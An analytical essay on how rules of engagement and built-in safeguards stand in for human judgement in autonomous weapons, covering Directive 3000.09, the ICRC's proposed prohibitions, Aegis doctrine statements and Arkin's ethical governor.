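# Rules of engagement and built-in safeguards as substitutes for human judgement in autonomous weapons

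## Rules of engagement, built-in safeguards and the human decisions they replace

Rules of engagement are orders in which a military authority sets out when, where, against whom and how its forces may use force. Militaries wrote them for people, such as sentries, pilots and ships' captains, who learn the rules, look at what is happening and decide whether the rules cover it. An autonomous weapon, meaning one that can select and attack targets after activation without further action by a person, removes that decision. Whatever the rules require must therefore be in the weapon, or in the orders that sent it out, before it meets a target. Built-in safeguards meet some of these requirements. They are limits or mechanisms in the weapon, such as a boundary on the area it may search, an abort function or self-destruction, meant to prevent or stop a wrong attack.

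Machines have long done some of this work. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, traces American weapons of this kind back to a 1943 air-dropped torpedo that homed in on the sound of German submarines. The pressure to go further now comes largely from drones. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from CSIS, another Washington think tank, drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. Most of them depend on a radio link that jamming, terrain or distance can cut. A drone that can finish its mission without the link is very valuable there, but someone has to decide beforehand what it may hit.

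### What the rules contain, and what the law adds

Rules of engagement usually permit force because of what someone does or who someone is. Soldiers may respond to a hostile act, which is an attack or other use of force against their own side or those it protects, or to hostile intent, which is the threat of imminent force. The hostile intent rule means soldiers don't have to wait for the first shot, but they must interpret behaviour, such as a car speeding up towards a checkpoint or an aircraft descending towards a ship. A senior authority can also declare an enemy force hostile, after which soldiers may attack its members on sight, whatever they are doing. The rules usually also require positive identification, which US forces commonly define as reasonable certainty, with no percentage specified, that the proposed target is a legitimate military target.

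Air defence units use a simpler system with three settings. "Weapons free" lets them fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. "Weapons tight" lets them fire only at what they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. The practical difference between free and tight is whether units may fire at a contact they have not identified.

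Rules of engagement often also restrict certain weapons or places and specify who may approve which actions. A platoon leader might return rifle fire on his own authority but need a general's permission to bomb a building.

Rules of engagement overlap with the law of war but are separate from it, so a weapon can comply with one and still breach the other. The law binds every party to a conflict, and no commander can relax it. One authority issues rules of engagement for one operation, often in secret, and can change them overnight for reasons of policy or tactics. The rules can be stricter than the law, for example by forbidding fire on enemy troops across a border when a government fears escalation, but they cannot permit anything the law forbids. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, lists the law of war and rules of engagement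 separately among the things that anyone authorising or operating an autonomous weapon must follow.

Three legal duties matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attacker expects. Precaution requires attackers to do what they feasibly can to check the target, spare civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be wrong. States and lawyers disagree about whether a person has to make these assessments for each attack.

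### One attack, decision by decision

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes an attack he authorised as a US Ranger platoon leader in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. The attack is a useful example because people made every decision in it.

Before any contact with the enemy, a commander decides to send a force to a particular place, and a higher authority decides what rules it will fight under. The force then has to detect the enemy. Twenty hours into a firefight, Ramos learned from radio intercepts that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. Next, someone has to decide what has been found. His snipers, watching through high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Someone must then decide whether to treat this movement, in this spot, as the target, whether anyone else might be there, and whether to shoot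 now or wait for a better look. Ramos authorised the shooting. Even after that, a soldier who sees something wrong through the sight can hold fire, and anyone on the radio can call a halt.

Every report agreed, but the fire went to the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. This is the last step in the sequence, in which someone answers for the result.

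Having a person at each point does not guarantee the right decision. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and human operators made most of those mistakes. Having people at each point does provide a series of chances to notice that the facts no longer fit the plan, although sometimes, as in Khowst, nobody takes them.

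### Where the decisions go as autonomy grows

Soldiers call these steps the detect-to-engage sequence, or the kill chain. Automating the sequence keeps the decisions but moves many of them earlier, to engineers, mission planners and the commander who activates the weapon. The table compares three weapons used in situations that differ to varying degrees from the one Ramos faced on the ridge.

| What has to be settled | Remotely flown drone | Supervised ship defence | Drone with no radio link |
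|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a target | Commander and crew, applying the rules to the live picture | Designers and ship's officers, in criteria they set before the raid | Designers and planners, in a stored list of signatures |
| Which object to attack | Pilot or sensor operator | The system, among tracks that meet the criteria | The weapon, among signals that match the list |
| Whether the risk to others is acceptable | Commander, for this strike | Commander, on switching to automatic | Commander, before launch, for the whole search |
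| Whether to fire | Commander | The system, unless an operator stops it | The weapon |
| Whether to break off | Pilot, while the link holds | Operator, in the seconds available | No person; only a built-in safeguard |

The remotely flown drone is the most heavily staffed of these. According to CSIS's 2026 analysis, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone on one target takes three to six people: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer preparing the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike. Their decisions look much like those in Khowst, except that they see the target through a camera instead of a rifle scope.

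Ship and land-based missile defences automate some of those decisions because people may not have time to make them. A missile that appears 25 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in 83 seconds, and a large raid brings many at once. The US Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot, both in service since the 1980s, therefore have automatic modes for raids that would overwhelm their crews. Operators can override these modes and quickly return to human control, which CNAS notes is most important when friendly aircraft are nearby. The most important human decision is usually whether to switch the automatic mode on. After that, the operator can veto the system's actions, but the usefulness of the veto depends on how much time and information the operator has.

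Without a radio link, a human operator cannot veto a strike. The Israeli Harpy, a decades-old drone that Gregory Allen describes in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), can circle over a region for up to nine hours in its autonomous mode. It waits for radio emissions that match an onboard library of enemy radars, then homes in on the source and attacks. Engineers and analysts chose what went into the library, planners chose the region, and a commander approved the launch. They may have judged well, but they based their decisions on the situation as they saw or expected it up to nine hours before the strike.

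### A rule is not a safeguard

Harpy's library sets a rule by listing the types of radar to attack. A safeguard stops an attack that should not happen, whether the rule was badly written or the weapon misapplied it. One component can do both, as when a map boundary taken from the rules of engagement also confines a weapon whose recognition software has gone wrong.

Rules of engagement and safeguards still need to be checked separately. Suppose the enemy parks a listed radar beside a hospital. The emissions match the library and the position lies inside the permitted area, so the weapon attacks. Every part has worked as designed, so a reviewer who asked only whether the safeguards work would find no fault. But the attack may be disproportionate, because neither the rule nor the boundary took hospitals into account. An abort function would help only if somebody could see the hospital and stop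 the weapon in time. A reviewer who read only the rules could approve a weapon that has a good rule but no safeguards, in which a single misread signal leads to a strike.

### What Directive 3000.09 defines and requires

The United States issued the first formal national policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, as Allen notes in his commentary for CSIS. The 2023 text of that policy, Directive 3000.09, keeps its central test, under which a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that a human supervisor can override, such as ship defences in automatic mode. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

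Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous depends largely on what counts as a specific group of targets. Under the Department of Defense's glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. A missile that finds its own tank within a column the operator picked is therefore semi-autonomous, while the same missile sent to look for any tank of that model is autonomous. According to CNAS, a person chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target after the person activates it. The same drone can therefore be used either way. If its pilot locks it onto a vehicle before jamming cuts the link, the pilot has still chosen the target.

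The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon does not mention artificial intelligence. Harpy qualifies without machine learning, while a drone that relies heavily on machine learning is semi-autonomous if a person picks each target. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons. CSIS (2026) argues that the definition should also cover the command software that assigns targets to drones, since the actual selection increasingly happens there. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, would update the existing terms but keep their basic structure.

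The directive's best-known requirement is that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This does not mean that a person must approve every attack, although many people, including some senior officers, have read it that way. Allen's 2022 commentary for CSIS quotes an army colonel then responsible for counter-drone requirements, who said in 2021 that under existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle" to authorise the engagement. A four-star general made much the same claim two months later about lethal attacks on people. Horowitz (2025), who oversaw the directive's revision at the Pentagon, rejects this reading in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Congressional Research Service, which advises US legislators, likewise finds no prohibition on developing or using lethal autonomous weapons.

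It is harder to say what the phrase does require. The wording concerns what the design allows people to do, and the directive's review criteria place that judgement in the "planning and employment processes" for the weapon. A commander can thus exercise it by choosing the area, the hour and the type of target, and by deciding whether to launch at all. For a drone over a town, the appropriate level might mean a person looking at each target, while for a ship under missile attack it might mean a single decision to switch to automatic operation. The directive does not explain how to tell which level fits which case. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version makes clear what an appropriate level is or who determines it. The objection is right about the level but slightly overstated about who determines it, since for most new kinds of autonomous weapon the directive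 names senior officials who must be satisfied that the level is appropriate. A legal adviser's report that a weapon "meets the human-judgement standard" is therefore of little use to a commander unless it also states which decisions remain with people and what those people will know when they make them.

The directive's wording may also change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the Secretary of Defense, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Anyone relying on a definition from 2023 will need to check which text is in force.

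### How the reliance can fail

The directive seeks to avoid unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including damage to bystanders beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. It counts a weapon as having failed if it does not perform as its makers intended, even if nothing is broken. The causes it lists include coding errors, decoys, "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", human error and faulty interaction between operator and machine. Either of the last two can make any of the other causes worse.

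Reliance on rules and safeguards can fail in at least three ways. The surroundings may differ from what the designers and planners assumed, as when a neutral ship carries a type of radar that the weapon's library lists as hostile. An adversary may jam the link, feed the sensors false signals, set out decoys or break into the software. Or a sensor, a line of code or the abort function may malfunction. These failures need different remedies, since better knowledge of the area won't fix a broken abort function and a spare radio won't counter a decoy. However, they often produce the same symptoms. For example, a dead radio link registers the same way on board whether the cause is a hill, a jammer or a cracked antenna.

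## Which decisions in an attack can be left to a rule

A rule can take over a decision if sensors can measure everything the decision depends on, and if the answer will still be right when the weapon strikes. Few decisions in war fully meet that standard. A ship's radar can measure the speed of a missile, but no camera can show whether a man with a rifle is a soldier, a policeman or a farmer guarding his goats. Nobody can measure whether destroying a radar is worth the lives of the family next door, because that is a value judgement.

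For an autonomous weapon, the rule is usually a target profile, the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as signs of a target. A false match is a person or object that fits the profile but is not a lawful or intended target. How much can safely be left to a profile depends largely on how many false matches are in the area and how quickly a real target can become one.

### Five decisions, roughly from easy to hard

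A rule works well against incoming missiles. A ship's defences can measure a missile's speed, height and heading, and very little civilian traffic flies just above the sea towards a warship at 300 metres a second. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, compares the Phalanx, a gun that automatically shoots at missiles approaching American warships, with the anti-personnel landmine. Neither can tell friend from enemy or soldier from civilian. Most states have banned the mine, but the gun has caused no comparable alarm, because almost nothing except a real attack sets it off. A rule about speed and heading can't establish who is flying or why, so a friendly jet returning low and fast might match it. Human crews also misidentify aircraft, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did when they shot down an airliner in 1988. The rule also doesn't account for where the wreckage will land, which hardly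 matters at sea but does over a city.

A military radar is nearly as suitable. Harpy identifies one by comparing the frequency and rhythm of its pulses with a library. The law sets two conditions for attacking an object: it must contribute effectively to the enemy's military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The pulses are good evidence for the first condition but poor evidence for the second, because they would be the same even if the enemy had already abandoned the airfield that the radar protected.

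The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls radars, tanks and warships military objectives "by nature". Other objects become targets only through their use, location or intended purpose. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a target profile based on the sound, shape and course of an enemy submarine is unlikely to match a merchant ship, but one based on the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have borrowed will probably match the same trucks when they are full of fleeing civilians.

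When a person is carrying a rifle, software can detect a human shape, a long object and perhaps a uniform, and a rule can add conditions on place and time. But the legal question is whether the person is a combatant or a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting, and many armed people are neither. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection from attack if he wants them for personal gain, but is a lawful target while he is helping the enemy, and the theft may look the same in either case. Ramos, the former Ranger whose platoon fired on the wrong location in 2009, describes a child crouching by a road who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

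Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the modern rules on attacks, requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt. A confidence threshold in the software, such as 98 per cent before it fires, would typically not resolve that doubt, because the score would measure how closely an image resembles a rifleman and not what the rifleman is doing there.

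The law also protects fighters who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and a fighter can go from target to protected person in seconds. A rule could test for raised hands, a dropped weapon, a white flag or a body that has stopped moving, but any of these can be misread. States have never agreed on a single sign of surrender. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France treat a white flag as one, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier laying down his rifle can look much like one preparing to shoulder it. Wounded people often lie still, but so do snipers, and a man in agony may wave his arms or crawl towards the enemy for help. The ICRC adds that sending out large numbers of weapons that can't recognise surrender could amount to denying quarter, the long-standing offence of fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

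Weighing civilian harm against military advantage is harder still to reduce to a rule. A weapon could count warm bodies within the blast radius, measure the distance to a listed school and hold fire if either figure crossed a set limit. These checks would cover only part of the civilian harm, leaving out indirect effects such as the deaths of patients when a strike cuts a hospital's power. They would also leave out military advantage, which changes with the rest of the battle. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian on why this is difficult to teach to a machine. A learning system needs examples labelled as proportionate or disproportionate, but the law's terms are vague, perhaps deliberately, so precise labels can hardly exist.

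Masahiro Kurosaki, a legal scholar whom Jensen also cites, replies that the existing test of what a reasonable military commander would do is a product of history, and that lawyers could adapt it for machines. Perhaps they could, but a new legal standard wouldn't supply the missing labels. A more practical answer is to avoid the weighing with a rule, such as one that forbids any attack with a person within 300 metres. This confines the weapon to cases in which there is little to weigh, but it also lets some legitimate targets go.

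### People misjudge too

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks this exercise holds machines to the wrong standard. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and related papers, he argued that machines only have to keep to the law better than soldiers do, and he did not think soldiers set a high standard. He pointed to a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about one in ten reported mistreating them. A robot feels no anger, fear or desire for revenge, and it may have better sensors. It has no instinct to protect itself, so it can wait before firing. Arkin also designed software meant to keep a weapon within the rules.

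The most persuasive part of Arkin's argument is that a robot can wait. Hesitating may get a human sentry killed, but with a robot it risks only money. A commander can therefore order the robot to fire only on someone who has already fired. The robot then has to detect what a person has just done, which is easier than identifying who he is. But this helps only if armies choose to give such an order. Corn, who is sympathetic to these weapons, would not make it the general rule. The law lets soldiers attack enemy fighters on sight, and he thinks that denying a machine the same authority would give the enemy "an unjustified windfall". If commanders agree with Corn, much of the advantage Arkin sees in robots would be lost.

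In his essay, Ramos recounts authorising fire that wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight, even though he had air support and experienced troops. He concludes that a person must keep the decision to kill. The incident could easily support the opposite conclusion, and he concedes that software comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome. He would let such a system inform the decision but not make it.

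However, his mistake doesn't fit Arkin's diagnosis very well either. Ramos mentions unease among his squad leaders, who must have been exhausted after twenty hours of fighting, but no rage or panic. By his account, several sources agreed with each other and were wrong. A weapon with the same inputs and a rule to fire when independent sources agree would have fired too. Better sensors might have saved the two Rangers, but a calmer decision-maker probably wouldn't have.

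Replacing the soldier does not remove human error, because people still write the target profile, choose the area and decide what to test. They have more time and less fear than a platoon leader, which helps, but they can't see the place being attacked. Their mistakes also spread further, since a flaw in a profile is repeated in every weapon that carries it, while a tired officer's bad decision affects one place. But engineers who find the flaw can correct every copy, which armies have not been able to do with their officers' judgement.

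The fact that people also misjudge is a good reply to anyone who assumes that human judgement is reliable, but it does little to justify any particular weapon. To assess a weapon, a reviewer needs error rates for it and for people doing the same task in the same surroundings. Neither Arkin's survey nor Ramos's story provides them. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little clutter to confuse a sensor. He objects to their use in close combat on the ground.

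The ICRC holds that ethics requires human agency and intention in decisions to use force, so even a weapon that never hit the wrong person could be unacceptable. Ramos makes a related objection, that computers treat people like any other target. One reply is that the same is true of an artillery shell, and that a civilian would rather survive a machine's decision than die from a person's. But a person did choose where to aim the shell, and evidence won't settle how much that choice should count against a lower death toll. It seems to matter a great deal when a weapon selects individual people and hardly at all when it selects a missile.

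### Whether the law requires a person

Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, argues that the legal debate has focused on the wrong question. He finds that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which sets out the duty of precaution, requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. If a machine could one day do the analysis better, he would want the machine to do it. He cites Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself".

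The ICRC, by contrast, reads the same treaty as requiring people to decide whether an attack is lawful. Article 57 places several duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which the ICRC takes to mean people. In its view, a machine may carry out technical tasks, but people must judge lawfulness on the facts of each case and remain accountable for that decision. The ICRC also cites a 2022 statement in which 70 states stressed the need for human control, judgement and involvement in the use of weapons. Jensen points out that states disagree about what this means in practice. The British government, for example, has said that direct human involvement in every action of a system may not be practical or desirable.

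Jensen is more persuasive on the narrow question of whether the law requires a human to judge each strike. The text doesn't expressly say so, and states have not agreed that it implies this. But he also insists that no state may field a weapon that cannot apply the rules, and he accepts that the technology of 2020 lacked human-like judgement, though he leaves open whether that will change. Even a reviewer who agrees with him completely still has to find out whether a particular weapon can tell a surrendering man from a fighting one.

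Jensen uses a scenario from the researcher Merel Ekelhof to show how little the person who delivers a weapon may know. An F-16 pilot sets out to bomb an enemy position, but bad weather hides it, so the pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system. The pilot never gathers intelligence or does any legal analysis. Ekelhof concludes that control in a modern military is spread across many people. Jensen adds that responsibility is too, and that there is therefore no gap in responsibility when a machine carries out the attack.

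The scenario is realistic, but it doesn't quite match the case at issue. Before the pilot took off, a targeting cell that included a lawyer had reviewed that particular target, considering its position on that day and what stood near it. When a commander sends a weapon to look for any radar of a certain type, the weapon may find one that nobody has considered.

The two sides are closer on the need for a way to stop an attack. Jensen says every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using evidence it receives from outside or gathers itself. The ICRC wants a person to be able to intervene in time, and the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself where that isn't possible. It adds that instructions issued before an attack, or features such as automatic deactivation, don't by themselves satisfy the duty of precaution. It also says the law may require a commander to use a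 different weapon if doing so is feasible and would let a person step in to spare civilians.

### Training the weapon like a soldier

Corn, also a law professor, says that a soldier is already an autonomous weapon system. Commanders train him, limit his discretion through orders and then rely on his judgement. Some soldiers will break the law whatever their training, yet nobody thinks it unlawful to deploy soldiers. Corn would accept an autonomous weapon on similar terms, provided that its makers and reviewers have prepared it at least as carefully as commanders prepare soldiers.

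Corn proposes three measures. The military must define narrowly what the weapon is for and how it may be used, much as a commander gives a unit a task and a purpose. The state must set a standard of legal compliance for the weapon to meet before anyone fields it. Then lawyers who understand the technology must review the weapon against its intended use. Corn wants the standard to be higher than the one for soldiers. He argues that experts can inspect and debug software, whereas a dangerous flaw in a person may stay hidden until that person acts on it. He adds that a field commander can shape a new recruit by example and discipline but has almost no influence over how the weapon reasons.

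Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable for war crimes by their subordinates that they should have foreseen. Corn's most original proposal is to extend this liability from the commander who uses the weapon to the official who decided to procure and field it, which he calls "procurement responsibility". He admits that this strains the doctrine, because procurement officials rarely command anyone.

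Comparing an autonomous weapon to a soldier is a better argument for preparation than a description of what preparation achieves. A soldier can notice that an order no longer makes sense, ask his sergeant about it or refuse to carry it out. Corn himself compares an autonomous weapon to a raw replacement who joins a unit mid-battle, and says that even this recruit would soon learn something from those around him. He also seems too confident that debugging will work on systems that rely on machine learning. The ICRC warns that the workings of such systems may be too opaque for a user or reviewer to predict or explain, and it considers a weapon with that problem indiscriminate by nature.

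Corn also reads the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 as requiring weapons that can exercise something like human judgement when applying distinction or proportionality. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise their own judgement, which is a much easier requirement to meet.

Moving responsibility towards procurement also has a drawback. Suppose reviewers approve a weapon for open country and a field commander releases it over a suburb. The people who tested it did their work properly, and only the commander knew about the suburb. Corn doesn't excuse a commander who deliberately uses a weapon unlawfully. The harder cases involve a commander who trusted the approval and didn't ask what it covered. Any shift in liability should therefore make the procurement official liable as well as the commander who chose the place, not instead of them.

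### The proposal to ban weapons aimed at people

The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and any autonomous weapon that targets people directly. One of its officials stressed to Al-Monitor (2026) in August that it doesn't want to ban all autonomous weapons.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty language for the second prohibition, which would outlaw developing or using weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or weapons whose target profile otherwise represents people. Another clause would restrict all other autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, so they could attack the radar but not the borrowed truck. The states discussing the subject in Geneva had left both provisions out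 of their draft. In November they failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, which the ICRC (2026) regretted.

The main argument for the ban comes from the cases of the rifle and the white flag. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawfully attacking civilians or fighters who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, which may use force only when absolutely necessary, and to armed groups and criminals.

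Corn objects that soldiers lose respect for the law when it forbids useful weapons that could comply with its basic principles. He also doubts that states would accept an outright ban. The ICRC says a ban would work best before armies develop weapons of this kind, and it can point to blinding lasers, which states prohibited in 1995 before anyone had used them on the battlefield. Its other main precedent, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, greatly reduced the number of victims, but some military powers have refused to give the mines up.

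The proposed line between objects and people can also look arbitrary. It would allow a weapon to home in on a tank and kill the crew inside, but ban one that homes in on a soldier walking beside it. The ICRC reasons that a tank remains a military object from launch to impact, whereas a person's status can change at any moment. This is right about the tank, but its crew may also be trying to surrender, and an anti-tank weapon is no better at detecting that than an anti-personnel one. Restricting weapons to targeting objects therefore reduces the problem of surrender but does not remove it.

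The case against weapons that select people as targets is strong on present evidence. Clearing civilians from an area would protect them, but any enemy soldier there could still be wounded or surrender. If engineers built a weapon that reliably recognised surrender and injury, the legal argument would weaken considerably, but the ethical one would remain.

### A judgement about a class of cases

Rules of engagement have always covered classes of targets. An order that permits fire on members of a hostile force applies to thousands of people its author will never see. But a soldier applying the order can still consider whether a particular person belongs to the class and whether the author would have wanted an exception. Nobody can do this once an autonomous weapon is on its way without a communications link, so the commander has in effect approved every strike that its target profile might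 trigger, anywhere in the area, until the weapon stops searching.

The ICRC draws the same conclusion. It says that users must assess in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and period of operation, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. This is demanding, but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. The ICRC accepts a judgement about a class of strikes if the limits are tight enough for a person to think through what might happen.

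Whether the judgement is sound depends on the place as much as on the weapon. Suppose a profile matches 95 per cent of the enemy's military trucks and 1 per cent of civilian ones. In a district with 20 military trucks and 2,000 civilian ones, it would match on average 19 military trucks and 20 civilian ones, so more than half of the matches would be civilian. On a desert road with 20 military trucks and 10 civilian ones, the same profile would match on average 19 military trucks and 0.1 civilian ones, or about one false match in every 190.

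Each strike has to be lawful, so a good average isn't enough. The ICRC says that activating a weapon against troop carriers would be indiscriminate if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. It says the same of activating a weapon without knowing what else could set it off. Corn is right that the law doesn't demand zero risk, from soldiers or from machines, and the ICRC's wording covers only what users can reasonably foresee. Together, their positions suggest a workable test, in which the commander pictures the worst strike the rule could foreseeably produce and launches only if he would have approved that strike or can prevent it.

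For missile defence at sea, the worst case may be a friendly aircraft, and the commander can usually keep friendly aircraft away. For a weapon that attacks radars, it is a radar beside a hospital, so someone has to check the likely sites beforehand and exclude any where an attack would endanger civilians. For a weapon that attacks riflemen, it is a man trying to surrender, and the commander cannot rule that out by choosing where or when to use the weapon. The commander's information also goes out of date. A radar site that stood in empty fields when the weapon was launched may have refugees camped around it eight hours later.

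## Turning rules of engagement into conditions a machine can apply

A warship's orders might include this rule: "You may fire on an aircraft that shows hostile intent towards the ship, unless you have identified it as friendly or civilian. Warn it first if there is time." A watch officer could apply it after a short briefing. A computer can't apply it until someone replaces the words with things that the ship's sensors measure. With invented numbers, the result might be to fire on any aircraft within 60 kilometres if all of the following are true:

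- It is flying faster than 200 metres a second.
- Its course will take it within 5 kilometres of the ship.
- The ship has received no valid friendly code from it.
- The ship has received no civilian code from its transponder, the radio that answers radar signals with an aircraft's identity.
- It has neither answered a radio warning nor turned away.

The table applies these conditions to four illustrative radar tracks.

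| Track | Speed and height | Closest approach | Replies received | What the rule does | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship missile | 300 m/s at 10 m | 0 km | None | Fires | Fire |
| Friendly fighter returning | 250 m/s at 3,000 m | 1 km | Friendly code | Holds fire | Hold fire |
| Airliner with a failed transponder | 240 m/s at 10,500 m | 2 km | None | Fires | Hold fire |
| Slow attack drone | 50 m/s at 300 m | 0 km | None | Holds fire | Fire |

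The rule gives the right result for the missile and the fighter, but the weapon would also shoot down the airliner and fail to fire at the drone. A ceiling of 5,000 metres would spare this airliner but also any bomber at the same height. Lowering the minimum speed to 40 metres a second would catch the drone, along with most helicopters and light aircraft. Flight schedules and maps of air routes would help more, although a diverted flight wouldn't match them.

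Each step of the translation loses information. Hostile intent is a conclusion about what a pilot means to do, which no sensor can measure, so the programmer uses speed, course and silence instead. Setting numerical thresholds for these means that an aircraft flying at 201 metres a second is a target while one at 199 is not. The data also show only the signals the ship received, which may not identify the aircraft correctly. A missing identification code could mean an enemy, a blown fuse or an aerial blocked by the ship's own mast.

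Machine-applied conditions also leave out the purpose of the rule. An officer who sees a silent aircraft at cruising height on a commercial route may realise that the rule was not meant for that case. Machines do "precisely what they are programmed to do" (Scharre, 2016, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*) and cannot depart from their instructions.

Sometimes that would be an improvement. The airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down had a working transponder, and the ship's records showed it climbing, but crew members reported a descending fighter. A machine that checked only those two readings would probably have held fire.

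### Aegis and its doctrine statements

The Vincennes carried Aegis, the Navy's ship defence system, which lets crews write such conditions themselves, in what the Navy calls doctrine statements. Each statement combines tests of a radar track's properties, such as speed, height, range, heading and identification, with an action to take when a track passes them all. Some statements only label the track or alert an operator, while others start an engagement. A crew can keep several active at once for different kinds of threat and switch them on and off as the ship moves.

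Crews also choose how much the system may do without them. Scharre's later book, *Army of None* (2018), describes four levels. In manual operation, people carry out each step. In Semi-Auto SM, named after the Navy's Standard Missile, the system prepares the shot and an operator decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the preparation, but a person must still act before anything fires. Only Auto-Special fires by itself at whatever matches the active statements, unless someone stops it.

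Conditions written on board have an advantage over rules installed at the factory, because the people who write them know which airliners pass overhead and can change a statement that keeps selecting the wrong tracks. They can also see what a statement would select before they let the system fire. But in Auto-Special, the airliner in the table would still be a target unless somebody noticed it in time. A system can also apply a condition correctly and still hit the wrong target. In 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British jet after the jet matched the system's criteria for a missile.

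### Arkin's ethical governor

Doctrine statements specify when to fire. Ronald Arkin, who made the moral case for robot soldiers discussed earlier, wanted a separate component to check every proposed attack against the law and the rules of engagement. He named it the ethical governor, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. His group at Georgia Tech designed it between 2007 and 2009 with US Army funding and ran a prototype in simulation.

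The governor, one of four parts in Arkin's design, sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. Just Security's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, a summary of his book, describes two other parts, one that limits which actions the robot can choose in the first place and one that tightens the constraints after something has gone wrong.

Each constraint in the governor is either a prohibition or an obligation. It has a plain-language description, a switch that makes it active or inactive, and a logical formula. The formula for protecting cultural property, for instance, is true when the system has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Constraints from the law of war are stored in long-term memory, which two people must unlock to change. Rules of engagement for the current mission are kept in short-term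 memory, where staff can replace them more easily.

Write F₁ to Fₙ for the active prohibitions, O₁ to Oₘ for the active obligations, λ for the system's certainty about the target and τ for the minimum that the mission requires. The governor lets a proposed attack continue only if

λ ≥ τ, and none of F₁ … Fₙ is true, and at least one of O₁ … Oₘ is true.

An attack that passes then goes to a second stage, which limits the expected harm to civilians:

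1. Take the most effective weapon available against this target.
2. Consider each release point from which it would destroy the target. Discard any that would break a prohibition, such as one that would damage a hospital, and estimate the casualties and damage for the rest.
3. Keep the release point with the lowest estimate.
4. Compare that estimate with the limit for a target of this importance. If it is acceptable, allow the attack.
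5. If it isn't, go back to step 2 with the next most effective weapon. If no weapons remain, hold fire.

The limits come from a table with five levels of military importance. The table allows no collateral damage for a target at the lowest level, a low amount at level two, and even a high amount at level five. Arkin's group invented the values for the demonstration.

In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral inside the area where it was allowed to attack. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. No prohibition applied to the convoy, and a rule of engagement required attacks on convoys. The governor selected a 500-pound bomb and a release point that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

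The taxi example shows a flaw in the search. The algorithm stops at the first weapon with an acceptable result, so it never checked whether one of the drone's smaller missiles would have spared the taxi. The duty of precaution requires attackers to choose means that minimise civilian harm where this is feasible. The bomb might still have been the right choice, since the missile was much less likely to destroy the convoy, but the algorithm didn't compare the two. A programmer could fix this fairly easily.

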